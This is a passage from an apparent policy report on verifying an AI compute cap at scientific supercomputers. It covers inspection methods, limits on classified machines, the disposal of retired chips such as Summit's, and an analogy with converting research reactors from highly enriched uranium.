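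These checks would work well for a weather model, whose data consist of temperatures, winds and similar measurements, but badly for a model trained on research papers and computer code. Such data are legitimately scientific, but they also teach a model to write, reason and program. Inspectors could therefore find every document acceptable even though the model was a general one. Baker and colleagues also warn that an owner could disguise data or generate synthetic data to pass the checks.

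Testing the model itself would help. Shavit suggests rules based on how well a model performs on chosen tasks, so inspectors could test saved copies on general work such as law questions or ordinary programming. A high score would be good grounds for stopping the run, but a low score would be weaker evidence that the run is allowed, because further training might bring out abilities that the test missed. Inspectors should also test the model from which a run starts, since a laboratory could take a published general model and train it further on scientific data.

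### Limits built into the machine

A centre could also make large training runs harder, whatever users declare. The mildest way is to limit the length of jobs. The 48-hour limit on Alps did not stop the Apertus team, but it gave the centre regular chances to inspect. Long simulations can save their state and resume, as training runs do, so the main effect on scientists would be extra waiting between jobs.

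Slower links between groups of nodes would do more, although the type of slowdown matters. Suppose a machine is split in half, with each half training a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the halves must exchange about 140 gigabytes after every iteration. This would take 14 seconds over a link carrying 10 gigabytes a second, so a 5.4-second iteration would take two to four times as long, depending on how much of the exchange overlaps with other work.

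Adding a delay to each message would slow scientific simulations more than forbidden training. The 1.25 km ICON simulation on JUPITER ran about 146 times faster than real time. With a ten-second time step, its nodes would need to exchange results about 15 times a second. A delay of a tenth of a second would make that simulation take about two and a half times as long, but would add only 2 per cent to the training iteration.

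Limiting bandwidth is therefore the better choice for a model like ICON, in which each half of the machine sends the other only the values along its edge. It would considerably slow ECMWF's global model, which rearranges data across the whole machine at every time step. It would also become less effective against training as developers learn to exchange updates less often.

Cutting a machine off from outside networks would prevent it from joining a training run at another site and make it harder to take a finished model out, but it would not stop training on data already inside. It would also seriously disrupt open science, whose users mostly work remotely, and weather centres, which need new observations every few hours. An inbound-only link would let the observations in, but the centres would need another route to send out their forecasts.

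### Classified machines

El Capitan could exceed the draft's training ceiling in 16 hours, but it runs simulations of nuclear weapons that the United States would be extremely reluctant to show to a foreign inspector. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at such sites, but the automated equipment might still reveal secrets.

A detailed recording of power use could leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. A laboratory might reasonably worry that a recording made during a warhead simulation would reveal something about the calculation. Slower, less detailed measurements would be safer but would make training easier to hide.

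Some arms control methods limit what inspectors learn. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the perimeters of former missile factories without going inside, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. Under a similar arrangement for El Capitan, inspectors would measure the electricity entering the building and check that no undeclared chips arrived. This would confirm the size of the machine and when it was running, but not what it was computing.

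Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. This shows that they were willing to share technical measurements of nuclear weapons systems if the other side did the same. But the missile data revealed performance that the treaty limited, whereas data from El Capitan could reveal warhead designs, which nobody would need to know to verify an AI agreement.

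Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could analyse a laboratory's sensitive data without the laboratory handing it over. Inspectors would bring computers that they trusted into a secure room at the laboratory and guard the equipment. The laboratory would control the outside of the room and everything that left it. The computers could compare power readings with the declared work and release a single answer, such as whether the records were consistent. Both sides would examine the design of the sensors beforehand, and the laboratory could take some sensors apart to check for hidden functions.

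No one has tested such a room for this purpose. The inspectors' computers might have to run part of the weapons code to predict a simulation's power use, and the laboratory would need to be very confident that nothing could leak. Whistleblowers would be less help than at an open centre, because staff accept strict secrecy and the laboratory could involve only a few trusted people in a violation.

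If inspection is unacceptable, negotiators could instead limit what an uninspected machine can do. A machine with as many accelerators as El Capitan, but only the H100's double-precision speed and no fast low-precision arithmetic, would take nearly ten days to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take more than two and a half years, compared with 66 days on El Capitan itself, or roughly a year if programmers packed several small numbers into each double-precision number. The United States could then keep its weapons simulations private, but it would have to replace El Capitan's chips with ones that no manufacturer currently sells.

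## What happens to chips from retired supercomputers

Monitoring a scientific machine protects an agreement only while inspectors know where its chips are. Centres usually replace a large machine after four to eight years, and a production cap would make the old chips more valuable because buyers could get fewer new ones. Summit, which Oak Ridge shut down in November 2024, would have needed about 11 days to reach the training ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Past machines have been shredded, sent to a refurbishing plant or sold at public auction, but it is unclear what became of the accelerators from the largest machines retired since 2024.

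### Six disposals

| Machine | Operator | Accelerators | Years in service | Stored data | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Oak Ridge | Nvidia GPUs | 7 | Unclear | Maker took them back; recycler shredded most |
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 28,080 V100s | 6 | Drives shredded | Unclear |
| Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | 17,280 V100s | 7 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Piz Daint | Swiss centre CSCS | 5,704 P100s | 8 since last GPU upgrade | Unclear | Unclear |
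| Cheyenne | US National Center for Atmospheric Research | None | 7 | Storage left out of the sale | Sold at auction |
| Hawk | German centre HLRS | Mainly a CPU machine | 4 | Erased in Scotland | Refurbished and sold |

Titan's disposal has the most detailed record. OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how the manufacturer, Cray, took the machine back in 2019. Eight Cray employees spent 23 days packing it up, and 15 trucks carried it nearly 1,000 miles to a recycling company in Dallas. The company shredded the CPUs and GPUs for their precious metals and sold only the memory for reuse. Cray said the GPUs' custom packaging made them hard to resell, but it kept some of them in use by sending them to another Cray machine as spares.

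Oak Ridge had planned to stop Summit after five years but kept it running for a sixth, according to OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024). *Summit Updates* (Maxwell, 2021) lists 28,080 V100s in the machine, up from 27,648 at launch. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) records that Summit ran until 15 November 2024 and that removing it was a major task for early 2025.

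The laboratory shredded the hard drives that held Summit's data, although none of the data was classified. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes technicians removing 32,494 drives by hand and feeding them into a shredder that destroyed one every ten seconds. Shredding is less necessary for GPUs, because their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A laboratory could therefore protect its users' data and still release thousands of working accelerators.

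Sierra ran classified simulations for the US nuclear weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). In October 2025, Gonsiorowski (2025, *LC User Meeting*) told users that the laboratory had retired it. Workers then took it apart on site, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. LLNL lists 4,320 nodes with four Nvidia V100 chips each. In Switzerland, CSCS switched off Piz Daint, which used P100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chips, in January 2025. CSCS's *Piz Daint* gives the number of P100s. Giuffreda (2025), in *Goodbye and thank you for your service!*, describes the shutdown ceremony but not where the hardware went.

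After the Hawk supercomputer in Stuttgart was retired, its manufacturer, HPE, shipped the parts to its plant in Erskine, Scotland, erased the data and tested the hardware, according to HLRS's *Hawk Gets a Second Life through Refurbishing*. HPE then sold more than 90 per cent of the machine to several customers, including some in the aerospace industry. Under a cap, a treaty body would have to track a shipment like this across a border and on to each buyer.

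### Surplus property in the United States

A US federal agency normally offers equipment it no longer needs to other federal agencies, then to state bodies, and may finally sell it to the public. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property agency, runs the listings and auctions. Schools and educational non-profits can also get surplus computers directly from agencies through a GSA programme.

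OLCF used the listings for six units of an old tape library. The US weather agency NOAA took four and paid for their removal. No federal agency seemed ready to claim the other two, so Oak Ridge found two private companies to take them, one of which leases equipment to large corporations. Tape libraries can't be used to train AI models, but a laboratory's accelerators could legally pass to private companies through the same steps.

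At the auction stage, GSA asks agencies to divide property into "reasonably sized groups of similar items", which encourages competition between bidders. This would spread a retired supercomputer's accelerators among many owners, and inspectors enforcing a cap would have to track each owner.

Chips auctioned inside the United States remain subject to export controls. A buyer would need a licence to send one to a Chinese supercomputing centre on the Entity List, as for a new chip. For other destinations, the restrictions depend on the type of chip. The American measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. The V100, used in Summit, scores 125 × 16 = 2,000, well below the main limit of 4,800. The accelerators in Frontier score about 6,100 and those in El Capitan about 15,700. Export controls will therefore restrict the resale of chips from Frontier and El Capitan more tightly than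 the resale of Summit's.

### Prices and buyers

The best public evidence of what a retired scientific machine sells for is the US government's 2024 auction of Cheyenne, a CPU machine in Wyoming. Twenty-seven bidders competed, and the winner paid $480,085, according to Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid*. Its 8,064 processors were selling second-hand for about $50 each, or $403,000 in all, so a buyer could have recovered most of the price by breaking the machine up. heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* puts the processors' list price in 2016 at over $21 million, which means they lost about 98 per cent of their value in eight years.

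The low resale value of old processors is a poor guide to the price of used accelerators under a cap. Old processors lose value quickly because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, and a cap would keep many of the newer ones off the market. Even without a cap, some old GPUs remain useful. VSC's *Genius decommissioning*, a notice from a Belgian computing service, describes the operators retiring a cluster's CPU nodes while considering whether to keep its P100 and V100 GPUs running for longer. The operators of Myria, a French machine with some Nvidia GPUs, planned to reuse its servers in other data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *France's CRIANN decommissions Myria supercomputer*.

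Public accounts trace retired hardware no further than its first new owner, and some do not identify even that owner. *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000* (Jean, 2024) does not name Cheyenne's buyer, but reports a guess by a member of the centre's staff that it was a research university. Stanford had taken Cheyenne's predecessor. HLRS does not name the customers for Hawk's parts either. These accounts would not show whether one of those customers had resold a processor to a smuggler. The auctioneer and HPE presumably know who paid them, so a treaty body could begin by requiring sellers to report their buyers.

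### What Summit's chips could do

WikiChip gives Summit's original 27,648 GPUs a combined peak of 3.456 exaflop/s in AI arithmetic, or 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second each. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives

27,648 × 125 / 989 ≈ 3,500 H100-equivalents

This is more than 200 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the Institute's draft would leave unmonitored. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the time to reach the draft's ceiling is

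10^24 / (27,648 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3) ≈ 965,000 seconds, or 11 days

*Summit System Overview* (Papatheodore, 2021) gives Oak Ridge's figure for Summit's peak, 3.3 exaflop/s, which would add about half a day to the time. Sierra's chips would take 18 days. Piz Daint's would take about a year because the P100 has no matrix units.

Summit's chips provide less than 0.01 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and they would need three years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. So they would matter mainly to a group that could not get new accelerators.

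Such a group would have serious trouble powering and cooling the chips. Summit drew up to 13 megawatts, according to OLCF, and few buildings can supply that much power and remove the heat. The cost of the electricity is less of an obstacle, since eleven days at 13 megawatts comes to about 3,500 megawatt-hours, or $350,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. H100s would use less than a third as much electricity for the same work.

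The buyer might also have to build a new network. The Cheyenne sale excluded the cables and optical fibres, according to heise online. A weak network would hurt Summit's V100s more than newer chips. Most V100s in Summit have only 16 gigabytes of memory each, so a model must be split between more chips, which increases the traffic between them. At 14 bytes per parameter, one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model in training needs 980 gigabytes, which would fill at least 62 of these V100s but only 13 H100s.

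Software also makes retired machines harder to reuse. Summit's nodes use IBM processors, which cannot run programs compiled for the more common Intel or AMD processors. Irfan Elahi, who managed Cheyenne's computing division, told Jean that makers stop fixing faults in the software and firmware of old machines, so a new owner needs its own experts.

A small company probably couldn't overcome these problems, and they explain why no one else took Titan over. Parts of it were no more attractive to buyers. OLCF quotes the data centre's manager, Paul Abston, saying that a buyer who wanted five of Titan's cabinets could probably get the same computing from one cabinet of new technology. But that is only an option if new technology is for sale, and under a strict cap the five old cabinets might be all the buyer could get.

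A government that wanted to cheat could avoid most of the difficulties by leaving a retired machine in place, where it would already have power, cooling, a network and experienced staff. A centre can run an old machine alongside its replacement, as Summit ran alongside its successor, Frontier, for more than two years. Inspectors should therefore treat a retirement announcement as a reason to visit, and keep checking until the machine has been removed.

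### Destroying chips or passing them on

Under Article V of the Institute's draft, retired AI chips, like broken ones, count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell parts unless the body allows it. Every transfer also needs the body's approval, and its inspectors may watch it.

Broken chips are worth counting because large machines produce many of them. Cheyenne had lost about 1 per cent of its nodes by the time it was sold. If El Capitan lost 1 per cent of its accelerators, the 445 broken chips would be equivalent to about 440 H100s, nearly 28 times the draft's limit. An owner who could write them off without evidence might repair them and build a secret cluster.

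Titan's disposal would have broken these rules. Cray kept some GPUs as spares, the recycler sold the memory, and the shredding took place a thousand miles away with methods the company keeps confidential. Inspectors would have had to count the GPUs at Oak Ridge, seal the trucks, and count the GPUs again at the shredder.

Shredding all 28,080 GPUs would take about 78 hours at the rate of the machine that destroyed Summit's drives, though removing the GPUs from their nodes would take much longer. At Livermore, the harder task would be agreeing on how foreign inspectors could watch, since Sierra's hardware had handled weapons data.

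The draft does not require owners to destroy retired chips. Scher and colleagues give transfers within and between member countries a presumption of approval, so Oak Ridge could offer Summit to a monitored data centre abroad. Such transfers matter to universities with little hardware of their own. The Swiss university EPFL gave its Helvetios cluster to the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina, where Nicolás Wolovick has seen computing programmes decline for lack of new equipment. "Without new hardware technical staff lose interest, scientists stop running computations," he told EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre.

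A donor might prefer to give many universities a few nodes each. The draft limits memory as well as speed to that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes. Thirteen ordinary Summit nodes, with 78 V100s, would have slightly less memory than that. They would need about 11 years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent of peak speed, so each gift would be nearly harmless by itself. Summit could supply about 350 universities this way.

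However, Article V forbids countries to break up a large cluster so that its parts escape monitoring. The ban is reasonable, because 350 unmonitored groups of nodes would together still contain 3,500 H100-equivalents, and a determined buyer could buy them up. Negotiators could make an exception for registered gifts, with serial numbers, a ban on resale and occasional checks that the nodes are still there. Visiting all 350 sites would be expensive for so little computing capacity, but the universities could send dated photographs of the serial numbers and inspectors could visit a random sample.

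Keeping the machine together and giving those universities remote access would be easier to monitor, but it would be expensive. Running Summit at its peak power for a year would use about 114,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $11 million at the same price. A rich country that wanted to help would do better to pay for time on newer chips if it could get them, and otherwise to keep the old machine running.

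Passing on the chips from Summit and Piz Daint under registration seems better than shredding them. When El Capitan retires, probably around 2030, the case for destroying its chips will be stronger because its accelerators have nearly 13 times Summit's capacity.

Negotiators could also let a laboratory receive accelerators under an exemption only if it agreed to surrender a similar amount of old capacity within a fixed time, either to a certified shredder or to another monitored centre. This would stop the exempt stock from growing with every replacement. The deadline would have to allow for some overlap, since scientists need the old machine while engineers get the new one working, but it could be much shorter than the two years that Summit and Frontier ran together.

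## The conversion of research reactors from highly enriched uranium

Many research reactors used to run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Since 1978, a US programme has converted 111 reactors and isotope plants to low-enriched uranium or confirmed that they had closed, and scientists have mostly been able to continue their work. However, several of the most powerful reactors are still waiting for a suitable fuel, and chips differ from uranium in ways that would make a similar switch harder in computing.

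### Enrichment and the 20 per cent line

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium has less than 20 per cent, highly enriched uranium has 20 per cent or more, and weapon-grade uranium has at least 90 per cent.

Scientists use research reactors as sources of neutrons to make medical isotopes, test materials for power stations and track lithium ions inside working batteries. Much of this work needs a high neutron flux, which is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. Highly enriched fuel raises the flux by fitting more uranium-235 into a compact core. Reactor flux rose nearly a billionfold in the 20 years after the first reactor started up in 1942, and the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016)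 credits highly enriched fuel with much of the increase. Some work is impossible without a high flux. Making useful amounts of californium-252, for example, requires atoms to capture several neutrons in rapid succession, and only two research reactors in the world were producing it in 2016.

The 20 per cent line dates from a 1954 memorandum in which the US Atomic Energy Commission set a limit for exported reactor fuel. A bomb needs more than a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. At 20 per cent enrichment the critical mass is 12 to 15 times as large as at 90 per cent, and a heavier mass is harder to bring together fast enough to explode. But a reactor uses more fuel when the fuel is less enriched, so the National Academies compare the two effects, with all figures relative to 93 per cent fuel.

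| Enrichment | Uranium needed to run the reactor | Uranium needed for a bomb | Reactor's fuel, measured in bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45% | 2 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| 27% | 3.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 13.6 | 0.32 |

If a reactor's yearly fuel would make one bomb when enriched to 93 per cent, it would make about a third of one at 20 per cent. The real gain is probably larger, because the table leaves out how much harder it is to build a bomb from less enriched material.

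Still, nothing changes suddenly at 20 per cent, and there are reasons to doubt that the limit is safe. Enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine tenths of the work of enriching it to weapon grade, so a government with its own enrichment plants could quickly do the rest. The quantities are also growing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes a commitment to supply 11.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent or somewhat less, mainly for new kinds of power reactor. The limit may be less safe for tonnes of material at commercial sites than it seemed for the fuel of one research reactor.

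### Denser fuel

An operator could not simply load weaker fuel, because the core would contain too little uranium-235 to keep running. Enlarging the core would have disturbed the cooling and the experiments around it. The Department of Energy's programme, called Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors, instead packed more uranium into the same space. The density a reactor needs is roughly

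new density = old density × (93 / 19.75) × penalty

where 93 and 19.75 are the old and new enrichments in per cent. The penalty, between 1.2 and 2, allows for effects such as the neutrons that the extra uranium-238 absorbs.

The densest of the three main fuels in 1978 had 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. The programme developed a uranium silicide fuel with 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre. Under the formula, assuming the smallest penalty, silicide fuel can replace highly enriched fuel with a density of up to about 0.85 grams. That was enough for many medium-power reactors, and operators in Japan, France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Poland loaded silicide fuel between 1994 and 2012. A reactor using the densest 1978 fuel would need replacement fuel with about 9.6 grams per cubic centimetre, twice the density of silicide fuel.

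The National Academies judge that many reactors converted without a significant effect on performance. The programme's rules made this likely, because a replacement fuel counted as suitable only if the reactor could still do its job at a similar cost. Reactors that would have lost a lot of performance therefore generally did not convert. The record is better evidence that money and time can prevent such losses than that scientists can tolerate them.

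The operators of Oak Ridge's High Flux Isotope Reactor and the University of Missouri's reactor expect the new fuel to perform worse, and plan to run the reactors at higher power after conversion to compensate.

Conversion may also keep a reactor out of service. *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the programme, describes a research facility at Kyoto University. Two of its three cores needed a new fuel, which took Japanese, American, Korean and French organisations about a decade to develop and make. NNSA reports that the fuel maintains the reactor's performance. But the facility had paused operations in 2021, and in December 2025 it was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

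### Exceptions with and without an end date

In 1986 the United States stopped licensing new research reactors that used highly enriched fuel unless they had a "unique purpose". Existing reactors had to convert once an acceptable fuel was available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Unique Purpose Exemption from Conversion* (1986) lists four purposes that could qualify:

- a project that serves the national interest and cannot succeed without highly enriched fuel
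- research on reactors that use such fuel
- research that needs a neutron flux or range of neutron energies available only with such fuel
- a specially designed core that could not work without it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected very few reactors to qualify for an exemption, and operators had to apply by September 1986. Its *Final Supporting Statement for Limitations on the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium*, prepared after a public consultation in 2013, still allows ten hours a year for each of two applicants to answer questions about their requests. Those requests had been open for 27 years, which had much the same effect as an exemption.

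A second weakness is that the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium* requires an operator to convert only if the federal government pays. An operator without funding can submit a statement saying so every year. In the 2013 round, four operators were expected to file such statements. This is fair to universities, which did not choose the policy, but it lets a government delay its own rule by not funding conversion.

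In 1992 Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium for research reactors. Under the *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992*, reproduced by Argonne National Laboratory, the regulator could license an export only if no low-enriched substitute could be used in the reactor, the recipient promised to switch once one could be used, and the US government was actively developing one. A substitute "can be used" if it allows "the large majority of ongoing and planned experiments" without a large percentage increase in operating costs, so an operator cannot refuse to convert because of one experiment.

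In 2005 Congress relaxed the export limits on highly enriched uranium for medical isotope production in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Isotope producers put pieces of uranium, called targets, into reactors to make molybdenum-99, whose decay product is used in most diagnostic scans in nuclear medicine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules*, Senator Richard Burr said the change was the only way to secure the supply of isotopes, while a bipartisan group of senators warned that it would help terrorists obtain material for a bomb. Several years later, the four companies that made 95 to 98 per cent of the world's molybdenum-99 all still used highly enriched targets, according to a U.S. Senate report.

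A 2012 law aimed to end the exception, and the government shared the cost of developing production without highly enriched uranium. In December 2021 two cabinet secretaries made the determination the law required. Alan Kuperman, who has long campaigned against civilian use of the material, welcomed it in a statement from the University of Texas at Austin (2021). All the major producers have now converted. According to the legal text on CustomsMobile, if a shortage returns, exports can resume for at most 12 months, and only if the energy secretary certifies that there is no other effective temporary remedy and Congress passes a joint resolution.

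The isotope exception lasted 16 years. It ended because the government helped to create a substitute and then closed the exception. The reactor rule of 1986 had no final date. In 2008 a petitioner asked for a final date for civilian use of highly enriched uranium, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) refused to set one.

### What the count of conversions leaves out

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that 39 of the 105 reactors then in the programme had converted. The current figure of 111 is not directly comparable because it also includes closed reactors and isotope plants. An earlier NNSA total of 109 was made up of 104 reactors and five isotope plants.

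The National Academies criticise this way of measuring progress. The programme counts a reactor as converted when its first low-enriched fuel element goes in, although some reactors take years to replace the rest. The count also leaves out how much highly enriched uranium remains at each site, and gives small and large users equal weight. The Academies estimate that eight American and European reactors together used about 370 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, more than half of it in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and the Oak Ridge reactor.

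Removing old fuel can take even longer than replacing it. Venezuela's only research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but its last 13.5 kg of highly enriched uranium did not leave until 2026 (Nuclear News, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026). Reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel have nearly all converted, and most of their highly enriched uranium has gone back to Russia. In 2016, Russia had more than 40 per cent of the remaining civilian reactors but did not consider converting them a priority, and its cooperation with the United States on the problem had almost stopped.

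### The reactors still waiting

NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists the reactors that are hard to convert, including those at MIT and the University of Missouri, the large ones in Idaho and at Oak Ridge, and others in Maryland, Belgium, France and Germany. Most need fuel about twice as dense as silicide fuel, so developers chose alloys of uranium and molybdenum.

Early tests of small plates went well, but in 2003 full-sized plates swelled and failed at high power. Swelling is dangerous because it can block the cooling water. Adding 2 per cent silicon to the surrounding aluminium helped in a later test. Each round of testing takes two to four years, because the samples must spend months in a reactor and then months cooling before anyone can examine them. In its budget request for 2009, NNSA expected to finish the whole programme in 2018. Tabirian reported that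 by 2016 the date had moved to 2035. The American version of the fuel is now in its final demonstrations.

Germany's FRM II, near Munich, is harder to convert. It opened in 2004, 26 years after the programme began, and runs on highly enriched uranium in the dense silicide fuel that the programme had developed to replace it. Its designers used the extra density to get more neutron flux from a small core. With the standard silicide fuel, the reactor would still need uranium enriched to 50 or 60 per cent. Only the densest molybdenum alloy would allow enrichment below 20 per cent.

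In 2016 the National Academies recommended switching high-performance reactors to fuel enriched to 45 per cent or less as an interim step. They estimated that every such reactor in the United States and Europe except FRM II could run on existing silicide fuel at that enrichment with little effect on its work. If the switch took five years, it would avoid shipping about 3.4 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium while better fuel was in development. The estimates were rough and left out details of cooling and flux that could rule out the switch at a particular reactor. The United States had not yet done the calculations for its own reactors, although European operators had for theirs.

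The case for an interim step is strong, because waiting for a perfect substitute keeps the most dangerous material in use longer. The main risk is that operators settle for the interim fuel and lose interest in converting fully.

### The same steps in computing

Applying this history to AI chips is a test of an idea, not a received view, so each part of the comparison needs checking. The closest equivalents are:

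| Research reactors | Scientific computing under a cap |
|---|---|
| Denser, low-enriched fuel | A chip with fast double precision and no fast low-precision arithmetic |
| Interim fuel at 45 per cent | A chip such as AMD's MI430X, with relatively less AI capacity |
| Safeguards, in which inspectors check records of nuclear material | Registered and monitored machines |
| 12-month export waivers | Extra chips for a named project, for a limited time |
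| Return of used fuel | Surrender of retired chips |

An H100 can do about 15 low-precision operations in the time it takes to do one in double precision, and an MI430X can do about four. A laboratory that chose MI430Xs over H100s for the same double-precision speed would therefore have about 73 per cent less AI capacity. That is slightly more than the 68 per cent reduction from changing a reactor's fuel from 93 to 20 per cent enrichment. A chip with only double precision would reduce AI capacity by 80 to 93 per cent, depending on how well programmers packed several small numbers into each large one.

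But computing has no equivalent of the enrichment level below which uranium is impractical for a bomb. Slower chips can still train AI, and an owner can compensate by using more of them. Science chips would therefore need a limit on their number as well as their speed, whereas low-enriched fuel needs much less control than weapon-grade uranium.

The 1992 export law offers a useful test of who needs an exemption. A laboratory would get AI accelerators outside the cap only if no permitted machine could run the large majority of its work at a similar cost. Most weather services would fail this test, since they can forecast on CPUs, but kilometre-scale climate modellers might pass. Negotiators could add this condition to any exemption design.

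Supercomputers should be easier to convert than reactors in one respect, because centres replace them every four to eight years and could change the type of chip at the next purchase. The youngest high-performance reactor in the United States was more than 45 years old in 2016, and its operators had to fit new fuel into an old design. Computing centres would still have to rewrite software, and if the obligation to convert depended on public funding, they could delay conversion for years, as the reactor operators did.

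Manufacturers might also be reluctant. The National Academies warn that if even one large reactor does not convert, the fixed costs of making the new fuel could become prohibitive for the others. A chip sold only to laboratories would have the same problem unless governments paid for it or guaranteed orders.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Research reactors consume their fuel, so a supplier can put pressure on the operator at every delivery. MIT's reactor needs about 3 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. El Capitan needs no new accelerators, apart from spares, for as long as it runs, so withholding the next order would have little effect on it. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the conditions before the supplier delivers the chips.

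Uranium is also easier to measure. Inspectors can weigh it and test its enrichment, its critical mass will be the same in 50 years, and the 20 per cent line has lasted since 1954. A chip's capabilities depend on software. The lowest estimate Barnett cites is that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, an H100 training in double precision could achieve in two and a half years what one training in 16 bits can achieve today, despite being 15 times slower. An agreement that also restricted AI research might slow this progress, but the rules for science chips would still need regular review.

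Small sites matter less in computing than they did in the reactor programme. A few tens of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium could be enough for a bomb, so the reactor programme had good reason to include universities. A university with 48 H100s poses little danger by itself, and the largest machines matter most. The reactor programme converted many of the easier reactors first and left the largest uranium users until last. A computing programme that did the same would leave most of the risk in place even after converting many sites.

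The programme covers civilian reactors, so it doesn't show how to treat weapons laboratories either. The United States kept highly enriched uranium for its warheads and submarines. A government could cite that as a reason to leave El Capitan out of any conversion, but El Capitan has more AI capacity than most of the civilian supercomputers.

The most serious difference is that scientists now want fast low-precision arithmetic, the same property that makes the chips dangerous. Reactor users needed a high neutron flux, not weapons-usable fuel, and a denser low-enriched fuel could provide it. Weather centres use low-precision arithmetic to train forecasting models, chemists use it for machine learning in their simulations, and emulated double precision relies on it. Retraining a weather model like GraphCast would take about a week on 48 H100s, but more than three months on 48 chips limited to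 the H100's double-precision speed.

Conversion could therefore work only for scientific simulation. A centre might run its simulations on converted machines, with light inspection, and send its AI work to a smaller monitored machine with ordinary accelerators. Neutron scientists already divide their work similarly. They can run many scattering experiments at particle accelerators that need no enriched uranium, but they still rely on reactors to test nuclear fuel and make certain isotopes. The division would be harder for programs that switch between simulation and machine learning at every step, because the two machines would have to exchange data constantly.
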